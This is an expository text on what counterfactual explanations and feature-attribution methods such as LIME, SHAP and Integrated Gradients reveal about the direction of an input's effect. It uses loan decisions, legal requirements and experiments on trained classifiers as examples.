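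Testing one input at a time takes only 300 runs for a model with 30 inputs at this spacing, and many attribution methods also run the model repeatedly. Testing joint changes takes far more runs, since ten new values and the present one for each of just five inputs give over 160,000 combinations. The guarantee also depends on the value the user assumes for L. If the true value is higher, the output could dip between two queries without the test detecting it.

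## Analyses of threshold decisions: what a counterfactual explanation does not promise

Most people whom a lender refuses see only the decision, not the score f(x) that must reach a threshold t for approval. A counterfactual explanation shows the applicant one other input, x_C, whose score would have reached t. Together with the refusal, this establishes only that f(x₀) < t ≤ f(x_C), where x₀ is the applicant's present input. Wachter and colleagues hoped that such explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what they could change to get a better one. But applicants who change something rarely end up at exactly x_C, and the inequality doesn't show whether any other input would be approved. It also gives applicants no reason to think the refusal was wrong, which they need in order to contest it.

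### From $4,000 to $14,000

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* describes an applicant aged 32 who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she raise her balance to $14,000 before reapplying. She plans to increase her income to $55,000 so that she can save $5,000 a year and have the money when she is 34.

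When she reapplies, she will be older, her income will have changed, and she may have saved a little more than $14,000. The bank's explanation doesn't cover these changes. Her plan relies on monotonicity, meaning that a higher balance or income than the counterfactual requires would also be enough. It also relies on the stability of the counterfactual, meaning that the advice still holds after moderate changes in other features, such as two more years of age. She might also assume stability around the input, meaning that the same advice works for similar people. If so, other applicants in their early thirties with similar incomes and balances under $5,000 would also get the loan after saving about $10,000 more.

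The paper defines the assumptions as follows:

| Assumption | Formal condition |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity in feature j, over a set of approved inputs that includes x_C | f(x + λe_j) ≥ t for every x in the set and every λ ≥ 0 |
| Stability of the counterfactual | for some l and u with l < x_C < u, f(x) ≥ t whenever l < x < u |
| Stability around the input | for some l and u with l < x₀ < u, f(x) < t ≤ f(x + x_C − x₀) whenever l < x < u |

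Here e_j is a step of one unit in feature j alone. The vectors l and u contain a lower and an upper limit for each feature, so they describe a box. Some limits may be infinite.

Monotonicity is closely related to the "support" label of Rago and colleagues, but it concerns the counterfactual input instead of the present one. Let the output be the decision, with 0 for refusal and 1 for approval. At $4,000, the balance supports the decision if no lower balance would get the loan and at least one higher balance would. This holds even if the bank approves only balances between $13,000 and $15,000. At $14,000, the balance supports the decision only if every higher balance would also get the loan. So an applicant who learns that her balance supports the decision at $4,000 can't conclude that saving more than $14,000 is safe.

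Trained models can behave like this too. The paper plots the decision boundary of a random forest with 20 trees, trained on Californian census data to predict whether a person has a high income. For the person in the plot, working more hours than the counterfactual recommends brings back the unfavourable prediction. Small changes to the person's original features also make the advice fail. A single decision tree trained on the same data has a much simpler boundary, and all three assumptions hold for it. An applicant can't tell from the counterfactual which kind of model a bank has, though a bank might be unlikely to use one as erratic as the forest.

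### Why monotonicity alone is not informative

The paper proves that a counterfactual explanation is uninformative if it has neither kind of stability, even if it is monotone. An uninformative explanation, in Günther and colleagues' sense, rules out no combination of predictions for a random sample of other inputs. The theorem assumes that the model could be any continuous function with values between 0 and 1, and that the features vary continuously across the population.

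Suppose the applicant knows that every balance above $14,000 would get the loan at her present age and income. These inputs lie on a line along which only the balance varies. A random sample of other people will almost certainly contain nobody on that line, because that person would need exactly her age and income. A continuous function can stay above the threshold along the whole line and still take any values at a finite number of points elsewhere. Her knowledge therefore doesn't rule out any combination of loan decisions for the people in the sample.

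If the counterfactual is stable, the applicant knows the decision throughout a box of inputs instead of only along a line. A random sample has some chance of landing in the box, and the explanation rules out a refusal for anyone there. The paper uses this argument to prove that either kind of stability makes a counterfactual explanation informative.

An applicant might find monotonicity more useful than the theorem suggests. If she won $20,000 tomorrow, only her balance would change, and monotonicity would tell her what she wanted to know. Banks also record ages and incomes in whole numbers, so other people may share hers. But the theorem's objection is relevant to a plan that takes two years, because by then her age will have changed too and she will no longer be on the line. Stability can also be useless in practice, since a box that allows her age to vary by only a week would make the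 explanation informative but wouldn't help her with such a plan.

### Explanation cards

The paper's remedy is an explanation card, which presents the counterfactual together with the region in which it holds. Its main example is a decision tree trained on the South German Credit data, a set of old credit records in Deutschmarks (DM). The card tells a refused applicant to open a savings account and save 100 DM, and adds the following information:

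- The advice stays valid for any savings above 100 DM, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account.
- Housing and other credits do not influence the prediction.
- Changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may alter the decision.
- The same refusal and the same advice apply to similar applicants who are younger than 26.5, have no checking account and have less than 100 DM in savings.

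The card therefore shows that more savings never turn an approval into a denial, as long as the other features stay within the region. Few people would guess that opening a new checking account could invalidate this advice, and a counterfactual alone would not have shown it.

The regions are easy to compute for a decision tree. The tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the applicant is older than 26.5, until the input reaches a leaf, and all inputs in a leaf receive the same decision. To find where the counterfactual is stable, the researchers follow x_C through the tree and collect the tests on its path. These tests define a box, and every input in it gets the loan. To find who else can use the advice, they start with the leaf that contains x₀ and keep the part that the recommended change would move into x_C's leaf.

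Suppose the bank in the $14,000 case uses a tree. In one leaf, it refuses applicants aged 30 to 40 with less than $10,000. In another, it approves those aged 25 to 38 with at least $12,000. An extra $10,000 would move anyone in the first leaf who is no older than 38 and has at least $2,000 into the second, so the card could carry the same advice for all of them. Someone with $1,000 would reach only $11,000, which is too little for the second leaf. The 32-year-old's plan would work as long as the second leaf has no upper limit on income below $55,000, because she would still be in that leaf at 34.

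A leaf is usually only part of the region where the tree's prediction is favourable, since neighbouring leaves may also be favourable. The guarantee on a card is therefore correct but may cover a smaller range than it could. The paper's second card is for a person with a predicted low income, and suggests a master's degree and 32 hours of work a week instead of 25. This advice holds for any number of hours from 32 upwards, but only if the person's education does not exceed a master's degree. A doctorate might fall into another favourable leaf or an unfavourable one, and the card doesn't show which. The researchers computed these regions for single trees only. A forest combines the leaves of many trees, so it is harder to find a large region where its prediction is always favourable.

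A lender can also train a classifier that can't violate monotonicity. Sarathi K, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactuals as Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, mark some features as "more is better", such as the applicant's income, and others as "less is better", such as the size of the loan. They impose these directions on the classifier during training. If an applicant's income is enough for approval, any higher income is enough too.

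The constraints also make counterfactuals easier to find. As one constrained feature varies, the decision can change only once, so their algorithm locates the change by repeatedly halving the range. It stops searching a feature if both ends of the range lead to a refusal. Like the algorithm of Marques-Silva and colleagues, this search can miss a successful value if the classifier isn't monotone. For the 32-year-old applicant, constraints on balance and income would guarantee that extra savings and a higher salary do no harm, but there would be no guarantee about her age unless it were constrained too.

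### Contesting a decision

Some applicants think the lender made a mistake, so they don't want to change their circumstances. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that when an explanation shows a feature moving the model's output in an absurd direction, this is weaker evidence of a mistake than it seems.

They trained a decision tree on 800 of the 1,000 records in a German credit dataset and picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. The applicant had asked for 1,344 and would have got the loan by asking for 1,382. LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs near the input, also gave the requested amount a positive weight. Most people would expect asking for more money to make approval less likely.

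Freiesleben and colleagues compare the model with the truth to work out what such a conflict proves. Let p(x) be the actual probability that applicants with features x repay, and let p̂(x) be the model's estimate. The lender approves when the estimate exceeds a threshold τ. A decision is wrong by the lender's own standard if p(x) and p̂(x) fall on different sides of τ. A monotonicity rule is a claim that p never falls, or never rises, as a certain feature increases and the others stay fixed. The claim is about borrowers, not the model, and it can be wrong. For example, very high incomes may go with irregular self-employment and a lower chance of repayment.

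Suppose that a rule is sound and that p never falls as feature k rises, but LIME gives the feature a negative weight, w_k. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the model's estimate must be wrong somewhere within a distance ε of the applicant, if LIME draws all its sample points from that neighbourhood, varies the features independently, and fits well enough. "Well enough" means that

E[(g(x) − p̂(x))²] < w_k² · Var(x_k),

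where g is LIME's linear model and the average and variance are over the sample points.

If the model were right everywhere in the neighbourhood, p̂ would equal p, so it would never fall as feature k rises. But LIME's line for that feature slopes down. Among functions that never fall, the one closest to a falling line is a constant, and the mean squared gap between the line and the best constant is w_k² · Var(x_k), so LIME's error would be at least that large. If the error is smaller, the model must be wrong somewhere in the neighbourhood. A poor fit doesn't show that the model is wrong, because the negative weight may come from LIME's approximation rather than the model.

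Even an explanation that fits the model perfectly doesn't show that any decision is wrong. The paper's counterexample has one feature, x, between 0 and 1, which equals the true probability of repayment. The lender's threshold is 0.5. For x above 0.5, the model estimates 2 − 2x, which falls when it should rise. For an applicant at x = 0.6, LIME reproduces this line exactly, with a weight of −2. The estimates are badly wrong, but they are on the correct side of the threshold for everyone within 0.1 of this applicant.

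The applicant at 0.6 gets the loan and has nothing to contest, but a case with a refusal is just as easy to construct. Suppose the model estimates 0.6 − x near x = 0.3.

| x | True probability | Estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 | approve | approve |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | approve | approve |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.70 | approve | approve |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | refuse | refuse |
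| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | refuse | refuse |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 | refuse | refuse |

The person at 0.3 could correctly complain that the model penalises them for a higher x, but its estimate for them is exactly right, and so is the refusal.

The counterfactual in the German credit case proves more than LIME's weight does. The model refuses a request for 1,344 but approves one for 1,382. If a larger request never makes repayment more likely, at least one of these decisions must be wrong. But the mistake might be the approval, and a lender could remove the inconsistency by refusing both requests.

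Freiesleben and colleagues suggest other kinds of evidence that bear on the applicant's own case. One is a factual error in the record, if correcting it would reverse the decision. Another is relevant information that the model does not use, such as a student's drafts when software has flagged an essay for suspected cheating. A third is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a lender's training process could have produced many models of similar accuracy, 30 per cent of which would approve the applicant. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 per cent of the models are wrong, so a model drawn at random from the process has at least that chance of being wrong about this applicant.

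Directions can still help people find errors. In the cancer example from the section on monotone models, doctors' expectations led researchers to a group of patients whom the network had staged incorrectly. The researchers had the patients' true diagnoses, but a refused applicant can't show that they would have repaid the loan. A wrong direction is a good reason for the lender to inspect the model and for the applicant to ask for an inspection.

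### When the other inputs move too

All these guarantees concern how the model responds to inputs, not whether an applicant can produce those inputs. In life, changing one thing often changes others. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a team choosing where to plant rice. A counterfactual might recommend a higher field, but if every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by 1°C, the predicted yield may not improve. The team could produce the recommended input only by also keeping the field as warm as before. Karimi and colleagues therefore search for actions instead of inputs, looking for the set of interventions that takes the least effort and leads the model to return the desired decision once all the resulting changes to the person's features are included.

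The direction of an input's effect can also reverse when other inputs change in response. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a lender that grants a loan if income minus spending is at least 1, in standardised units. The lender refuses an applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5, because the difference is only 0.5. If spending stays fixed, raising income by 0.5 is enough. But if spending rises by α for every unit of extra income, an increase of δ adds only (1 − α)δ to the difference, so the applicant needs δ = 1/(2(1 − α)), provided that α is below 1. If α is above 1, extra income lowers the difference.

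| Extra spending per unit of income, α | Effect of one more unit of income on the difference | Increase in income needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | +0.2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | no increase is enough |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | no increase is enough |

When α is 1.5, more income helps the applicant under the lender's formula alone, but hurts once the equation for spending is included. An explanation card for this lender could correctly guarantee that any higher income is safe at the present level of spending, and an applicant who relied on it could still end up further from the loan.

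Even with plenty of data, it can be impossible to tell whether an input raises or lowers the output for a particular person. Plečko and colleagues construct two causal models that show why. To make them concrete, suppose that a lender approves anyone with a score of at least 1, and that applicants can take a money-management course. Let U, which has a standard normal distribution, stand for everything else that affects the score. In both models, the score without the course is U. With the course, it is 1 + U in one model and 1 − U in the other.

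Because U is equally likely to be positive or negative, the two models predict the same distribution of scores with the course and the same distribution without it, so even a randomised trial could not tell them apart. But their predictions differ for an applicant who hasn't taken the course and scores 0.8. One model predicts that the course would raise the score to 1.8 and secure the loan, and the other that it would lower the score to 0.2.

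Records of the same people before and after they act could distinguish the models, and Plečko and colleagues develop methods for using such data. They also point out that U may change between two applications. A student who retakes an exam has much the same ability as before but may have slept better or worse. A recommendation can therefore fail even if it was correct for the person's circumstances when they first applied.

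An action can also raise the score without improving what the score is meant to predict. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) distinguishes recourse methods by whether they allow this. Ordinary counterfactual explanations and causal recourse may recommend changing an effect of a person's qualifications, which alters the prediction but not the qualifications. Improvement-focused recourse recommends changing only the causes of the qualifications. For example, it might recommend that a programmer take a course instead of posting more code online to appear active.

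*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when many people follow such advice. In its model, the score is linear, the effort an action requires grows with the square of the action's size, and people choose the actions that give the best return. Suppose a lender gives equal weight to savings and the number of credit cards, the two are equally easy to increase, and only savings make repayment more likely. Applicants will then put equal effort into both. If each action adds one point to the score, the score rises by two points, but true creditworthiness rises by only one.

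The lender's predictions are now too high. When the lender retrains the model on the new data, the weights change, and advice based on the old ones may no longer work. Avasarala and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people's responses are weak enough. Until then, a statement that more credit cards raise the score may be true when the lender makes it but no longer hold when the applicant reapplies.

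### What the law requires

Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation, from the organisation that used an AI system in a decision about them, of the system's role and the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, including a bank's assessment of someone's creditworthiness. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and if other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The article contains nothing about counterfactuals or whether a factor raised or lowered the output, so a bank could plausibly comply by naming the factors that mattered most.

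Article 13 of the Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* suggests that explanation cards could help with both duties, because a bank could build its explanation to the applicant from the provider's card. Under a 2026 amendment, Article 13 and the other technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15 will apply to stand-alone Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, a date that does not concern Article 86.

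The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds duties for decisions that a computer makes without human involvement. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the regulation contained no legally binding right to an explanation, but the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria has superseded that view. The ruling suggests that a lender might explain how far different data would have changed the result. This comes closest to requiring an explanation to give the direction of an input's influence, but a lender could arguably satisfy it by saying "with $14,000 you would have got the loan", which gives the result for only one value.

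The GDPR also gives people a right to contest such decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that this right should include access to one's own data, a chance to try other inputs on the model, and information about how much equally good models disagree. Trying other inputs would let applicants check for themselves whether changing an input raises or lowers the model's output. This proposal is an interpretation of the regulation, not settled law, and lenders may object that it would expose their trade secrets.

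In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender to give its principal reasons but not to say whether each factor was too high or too low, so the bank could presumably write just "account balance". Neither US nor EU law expressly requires the bank to tell the 32-year-old whether $20,000 would be as good as $14,000, or whether its advice will still hold when she is 34.

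## Experiments on trained classifiers: how often methods agree on direction

The impossibility theorems prove that an explanation's signs can mislead, but they don't show how often this happens in the models people train. To find out, some researchers compare the signs that different methods give the same input. Others change the input and check whether the output moves in the direction the sign indicates. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) calls the match between signs and measured effects directional faithfulness. Comparing methods gives weaker evidence, since two methods can make the same mistake, or give opposite signs because they measure different things.

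### Influence-driven explanations

Rago, Albini and colleagues (2020) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers*. Three of the four researchers later developed reinforcement explanations. They already used the labels "support" and "attack" in 2020, but with a different meaning.

A Bayesian network classifier calculates the probability of each class from observations and predicts the most probable one. The simplest kind, naive Bayes, has one class variable and treats the observations as independent once the class is known. A chain classifier links several of these, so that the prediction of one becomes an input to the next. The arrows in such a network run from the class to the observations, but the classifier predicts the class from the observations, so Rago and colleagues reverse the arrows and call them influences.

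Suppose that x influences y. The label depends on the probability of y's present value, and on how that probability would change if x had another value while everything else that influences y stayed the same. Rago and colleagues define three main versions:

- **Monotone.** x supports y if every other value of x would make y's present value less probable. It attacks y if every other value would make y's present value more probable.
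- **Stochastic.** x supports y if y's present value is more probable than it would be on average over the other values of x, weighted by how common those values are. It attacks y if the present value is less probable than that average.
- **Counterfactual.** x is a critical influence if every other value of x would change the prediction for y. It is a potential influence if it isn't critical now but changing it could change the prediction for y if the other inputs were different.

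Every monotone label is also a stochastic label, because a value that beats each alternative also beats their average. If x has only two values, there is only one alternative, so the two versions coincide.

Rago and colleagues also state that every critical influence is a monotone support. This is true when y has two possible values but can be false when y has three. For example, changing x might move the probabilities of three classes from 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The prediction switches from the first class to the second, so x may be critical, yet the first class has become more probable.

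### Deciding whether to play outside

The paper's running example is a classifier that recommends whether to play outside. It first predicts whether it is raining from the temperature and the air pressure. It then makes its recommendation from the wind, the temperature and the predicted rain. "Raining" is therefore an intermediate variable. On a day with low wind, medium temperature and low pressure, the classifier predicts rain and recommends staying in. Recalculating the probabilities for this day gives the following labels:

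| Influence | Probability now | Probability with other values | Monotone | Stochastic | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure on "rain" | 98% | high: 21% | support | support | critical |
| Medium temperature on "rain" | 98% | low: 98%; high: over 99.9% | none | attack | none |
| Rain on "stay in" | 96% | no rain: 9% | support | support | critical |
| Low wind on "stay in" | 96% | medium: 98%; high: 98% | attack | attack | none |
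| Medium temperature on "stay in" | 96% | low: 99%; high: 99.9% | attack | attack | none |

The two critical influences form a chain. If the pressure had been high, the classifier would have predicted no rain and recommended playing outside. LIME and SHAP connect pressure directly to the recommendation and omit the rain. When Rago and colleagues treated rain as an output, LIME gave wind a negative contribution, although the classifier doesn't use wind to predict rain.

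Influence-driven and reinforcement explanations treat temperature differently. The probability of playing outside is about 4 per cent at a medium temperature, 1 per cent at a low one and less than 0.1 per cent at a high one. Medium is the best value for playing outside, so in the influence-driven explanation it attacks "stay in". A reinforcement explanation would have no arrow from temperature, because raising and lowering the temperature both reduce the probability. The influence-driven label doesn't require the values to have an order, so it would work as well for a variable such as occupation. But it shows only that the present value is the best or worst available, not whether warmer weather would help.

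The label also depends on the input's current value. Low pressure supports "rain" on this day, but if the pressure were high and everything else stayed the same, it would support "no rain". In a reinforcement explanation that codes high pressure and rain as 1, pressure would attack rain in both cases.

### Nine classifiers

Rago and colleagues applied these definitions to nine classifiers. Six were naive Bayes classifiers for standard datasets, including German credit records and COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending. The other three were chain classifiers for Emotions, which has 72 observations and six classes, and for Asia and Child, two well-known medical networks. They sorted numerical features into bins, such as ten for age in the German credit data, and explained up to 250 test cases for each classifier.

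| Classifier | Links with a monotone label | Same label from LIME | Same label from SHAP | LIME violations | SHAP violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 100% | 99.1% | 78.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Shuttle | 83.6% | 82.4% | 83.6% | 6.8% | 6.5% |
| Parole | 65.9% | 65.8% | 65.8% | 13.2% | 13.8% |
| COMPAS | 65.7% | 65.7% | 20.4% | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| Car | 60.4% | 59.1% | 60.3% | 18.5% | 17.4% |
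| German credit | 51.6% | 50.1% | 38.2% | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| Emotions | 15.7% | 15.0% | 12.3% | 11.9% | 8.9% |
| Asia | 100% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Child | 80.5% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 2.5% | 5.6% |

The first column shows how often an input's current value was the best or worst one available. This held for every link in Votes and Asia, where each observation has only two values, but for few links in Emotions, where each feature has nine bins. A variable with more values has more chances for an exception. The stochastic version labelled every link in eight of the classifiers and 81 per cent of the links in Emotions.

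Monotone labels also take little computation for classifiers like these. They need one prediction for the present input and one for each alternative value, fewer than 60 in total for Child. By default, LIME runs the classifier on 5,000 sampled inputs. The slowest classifier in the study takes 40 milliseconds per prediction, so 60 predictions take 2.4 seconds and 5,000 take 200 seconds. This advantage depends on each variable having few values. The counterfactual version takes much more computation, and Rago and colleagues could not compute it for German credit or COMPAS.

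### What the disagreements consist of

On average, LIME gave the same label as the monotone version for 52.3 per cent of links, and SHAP did so for 43.6 per cent. Most of the disagreement with LIME comes from links that only one method labels, rather than from contradictory labels.

LIME labelled every link in the six naive Bayes classifiers, so it could agree with the monotone version only on links that the monotone version also labelled. The two methods agreed on about 97 per cent of those links in German credit, where the monotone version labelled 51.6 per cent of all links and LIME gave the same label for 50.1 per cent of all links. Agreement on the links that both labelled was at least as high for the other five classifiers.

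This agreement is partly expected, because a value that makes a class more probable than every alternative value would also makes it more probable than an average would, and LIME and SHAP measure something close to a comparison with an average. Naive Bayes is also unusually easy to explain. On a suitable scale, it adds up a separate term for each observation, so the effect of one observation doesn't depend on the others. The result is therefore weak evidence about models in which inputs interact.

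SHAP left about one link in five unlabelled in Votes, although changing any vote would have changed the probability. It agreed with the monotone version on 98 per cent of the Votes links it did label. In COMPAS, SHAP labelled only 55 per cent of links, and the published figures don't show how much of its low agreement there comes from missing labels and how much from opposite ones.

Agreement is low in Asia and Child because many effects pass through intermediate variables. Asia has two observations and six other variables, so LIME and SHAP can draw twelve direct links, but only three of these appear in the influence graph. The highest possible agreement is therefore 3/12, or 25 per cent, and both methods reach it. The same calculation for Child gives a limit of about 10 per cent. Rago and colleagues give this explanation for Emotions too, but only about 1 per cent of the links in Emotions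 join two predicted variables. Agreement there is low because the monotone version labels so few links.

### How often the labels are wrong

The last two columns of the table show actual errors. Rago and colleagues tested whether changing an input would move the probability in the direction that the label implies. SHAP's highest failure rate was 22.7 per cent, on COMPAS, and LIME's was 20.8 per cent, on German credit. The results headed "SM-IDX", which appear to be for the stochastic version, show violation rates of up to 18.5 per cent.

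These percentages are probably shares of individual changes, not of labels. In the German credit data, LIME labelled every link, but only 51.6 per cent of the links had a monotone label. At least 48.4 per cent of LIME's labels must therefore fail for some alternative value, far more than 20.8 per cent. If the percentages are shares of changes, a change picked at random would contradict LIME's label about one time in five. The 48.4 per cent figure is more relevant to applicants who want to rely on a label whichever change they make.

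One violation comes from Child, which diagnoses heart disease in infants. SHAP marked a patient's age as supporting the diagnosis, but changing the age made the diagnosis more probable.

LIME and SHAP also depend on random sampling, whereas influence-driven explanations are always the same for the same input. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares this noise with the effect of sorting a numerical feature into bins. With three bins of equal width, SHAP's scores shifted by a median of about 5 per cent of the total attribution. With five or more bins, LIME's scores changed no more than they did between repeated runs of LIME. The most important features kept their ranks throughout, but shifts of this size could reverse the sign of a score close to zero.

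### Small changes to neural networks

Neural networks are a harder test, because their inputs can interact in complicated ways. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022) includes such a test alongside its proofs. The researchers used five tabular datasets (wines, credit approvals, chess positions, E. coli proteins and abalone ages) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects). For each dataset, they trained ten small networks with different random seeds and explained 20 test examples.

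To measure the true direction, they made 20 copies of an example and varied only one feature, spacing its values evenly up to 10 per cent of the feature's full range on each side of its original value. The true direction was "up" if the average output was greater for the higher values than for the lower ones. They then predicted "up" whenever the attribution was above a threshold, and repeated this for 40 thresholds to see how well the method separated the two directions.

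SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which are local methods, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, all the methods were close to chance. Bilodeau and colleagues found similar results when they varied the size of the neighbourhood from 1 to 50 per cent of the feature's range.

This pattern fits the paper's main theorem, which applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients but not to the gradient. The networks were trained normally on real data, so the problem also occurs in models not designed to mislead.

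However, some of these failures would occur even in a linear model, because a value below the baseline reverses the attribution's sign. This happens for every below-average value when the baseline is the mean, but never when the baseline is the feature's minimum. Bilodeau and colleagues tried both baselines for Integrated Gradients, and the minimum generally did better, though it was still often close to chance.

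*InstaSHAP* (2025) raises a related objection. These tests concern a model's behaviour across a whole neighbourhood, which the full curve of SHAP values would show for an additive model but a single value doesn't. *InstaSHAP* argues that SHAP's real weakness is its handling of interactions, which tests that change one feature at a time can't expose. This is a fair criticism of the conclusion that attributions contain no information about direction, but it doesn't help a person who receives one number for each feature and reads the sign as a direction, which is the use that Bilodeau and colleagues tested.

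The test also requires an answer of "up" or "down" even when neither may be right. At the peak of a curve, the output falls on both sides, and the "true" direction is the one in which it falls less on average. Features with almost no effect are also assigned a direction, which may explain some of the poor results on images, where changing one pixel slightly usually makes little difference. The experiments therefore don't show how many features have a local monotone influence, or how often the signs are wrong for those that do. A correct answer doesn't establish such an influence either, since the output could dip before it rises.

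Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that tabular data gave better results because the networks had learned simpler functions. That would fit the results of Günther and colleagues, who conjecture that explanations of single predictions can be useful for every input only if the model is already simple.

### When the ranking of methods reverses

In a more recent test, SHAP ranked first and the gradient ranked near the bottom. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, trained small neural networks to predict bicycle rentals, California house prices and wine quality. These networks predict numbers rather than classes, but the test would also work for a classifier's score.

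The test starts with an input's features hidden and reveals their real values one at a time. It runs once from the most positive attribution to the most negative and once in the reverse order. If the signs are right, the prediction should rise early in the first run and fall early in the second. The score is the first run's prediction minus the second's, averaged over the steps, so a negative score is worse than a random order would get on average.

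| Method | Bicycle rentals | House prices | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1.01 | 2.35 | 1.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 2.23 | 1.37 |
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.59 |
| LIME | 0.08 | −0.68 | −0.66 |

These results conflict with the earlier experiments because the tests change income in different ways. Suppose an applicant has a below-average income and the score rises steadily with income. SHAP's value is then negative and the gradient is positive. Murphy and Shrestha's test replaces an average income with the applicant's own, which lowers the score, so SHAP passes and the gradient fails. Bilodeau and colleagues' test raises the applicant's income slightly, which raises the score, so the gradient passes and SHAP fails. Each method does well on the test that makes the same comparison it does, and Bilodeau and colleagues' test is the one to use for predicting the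 effect of a pay rise.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* describes tests like these as the result of three choices: which inputs to compare, what to count as a good match, and how to combine the results. The paper considers three established tests and shows that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One, called infidelity, compares the predicted and actual changes in the output, including their signs:

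E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²].

Here φ is the list of attributions, I is a random change to the input x, and s is the model's score. Of the other two, sufficiency measures how much the score drops when one keeps only the most important features, and comprehensiveness measures how much it drops when one removes them.

A method can identify important features and still get their directions wrong, so a good score on a test of importance is no evidence that the signs are right. In Murphy and Shrestha's house-price experiment, SmoothGrad had the highest score for comprehensiveness, which they measured by the size of the change regardless of its sign, but it scored −0.39 on the directional test.

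Newer results for image classifiers are as discouraging as the old ones. Murphy and Shrestha removed random sets of pixels from 1,000 photographs and compared the change in a large network's output with the sum of the removed pixels' attributions. Their own method had the highest correlation, at 0.08. The correlation was 0.02 for Integrated Gradients and practically zero for the gradient.

### A model that had learned the wrong direction

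Few studies compare the sign of a feature's attribution with the effect of changing that feature in a model that doctors might use. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) did so in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* for a classifier that predicts whether bladder cancer will return, using data from 435 patients in a British trial. For seven features, medical guidelines imply that a worse value should never lower the predicted risk. The researchers moved each patient's value one level in the worse direction, kept everything else fixed, and checked whether the predicted risk fell. They repeated this for 50 splits of the data.

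They also recorded how often SHAP's attributions ran against the expected direction, both for the original model and for one that they had forced to be monotone in the seven features:

| Feature | Risk fell when the feature worsened | SHAP against expectation, original model | SHAP against expectation, monotone model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 94.7% | 2.1% |
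| Tumour grade | 74.3% | 91.3% | 0.4% |
| Age | 40.0% | 38.9% | 10.8% |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | 10.8% | 5.5% |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| Recurrence rate | 7.6% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

SHAP reflected the more common direction for all seven features but usually made it look more consistent than it was. For example, increasing the number of tumours lowered the predicted risk in about one case in five, but SHAP showed a reversal in only about one in twelve. In the monotone model, raising one of these features can never lower the predicted risk, yet SHAP showed the opposite of the expected direction for age in 10.8 per cent of cases. The theory predicts that SHAP can produce such false alarms, and they occurred in this trained model.

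Abbas and colleagues say that SHAP does not reveal the reversal, but this is true only of the usual plot, which shows the ten features with the largest attributions and left out both tumour stage and carcinoma in situ. The signs of the attributions for those two features, shown in the table, did reveal it. Accuracy measures did not, since the original and monotone models performed almost equally well.

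The original model reproduced a pattern in the data. Cancer returned in 45 per cent of patients with the mildest stage but in only 19 per cent of those with carcinoma in situ, probably because doctors treated the more serious cases more aggressively. An explanation in which carcinoma in situ lowered the predicted risk would therefore have been correct about the model, but relying on it to understand the disease would be dangerous.

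For this reason, an expected sign is a poor substitute for a measured one. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) scores explanations of house prices by how often they give the expected sign, such as a positive one for extra floor space. A method could score well on this test by hiding a real fault in the model. Changing the feature directly and measuring the output avoids this problem. Freiesleben and colleagues likewise consider individual conditional expectation curves a more direct way than LIME to find a wrong direction. The test used by Abbas and colleagues in effect checks one step on each patient's curve, so it can miss a reversal further along.

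Errors are easier to distinguish from features that have no direction in artificial data, because researchers know the true directions. *φ-Table* reports 100 repetitions of an experiment with two linear features, one symmetrical feature, and several features that interact or overlap. Fitting a linear model to the outputs gave the correct sign for both linear features every time. But many of the features that SHAP ranked highly had no clear direction, so the method gave them no sign.

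### Inputs that influence each other

The tests so far change some inputs while keeping the others fixed or replacing them independently. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, consider what happens when inputs influence each other. Suppose a model uses only the activity of gene B, which gene A regulates. Integrated Gradients gives A an attribution of zero, which is correct if B stays fixed, but if B can respond to A, changing A changes the output.

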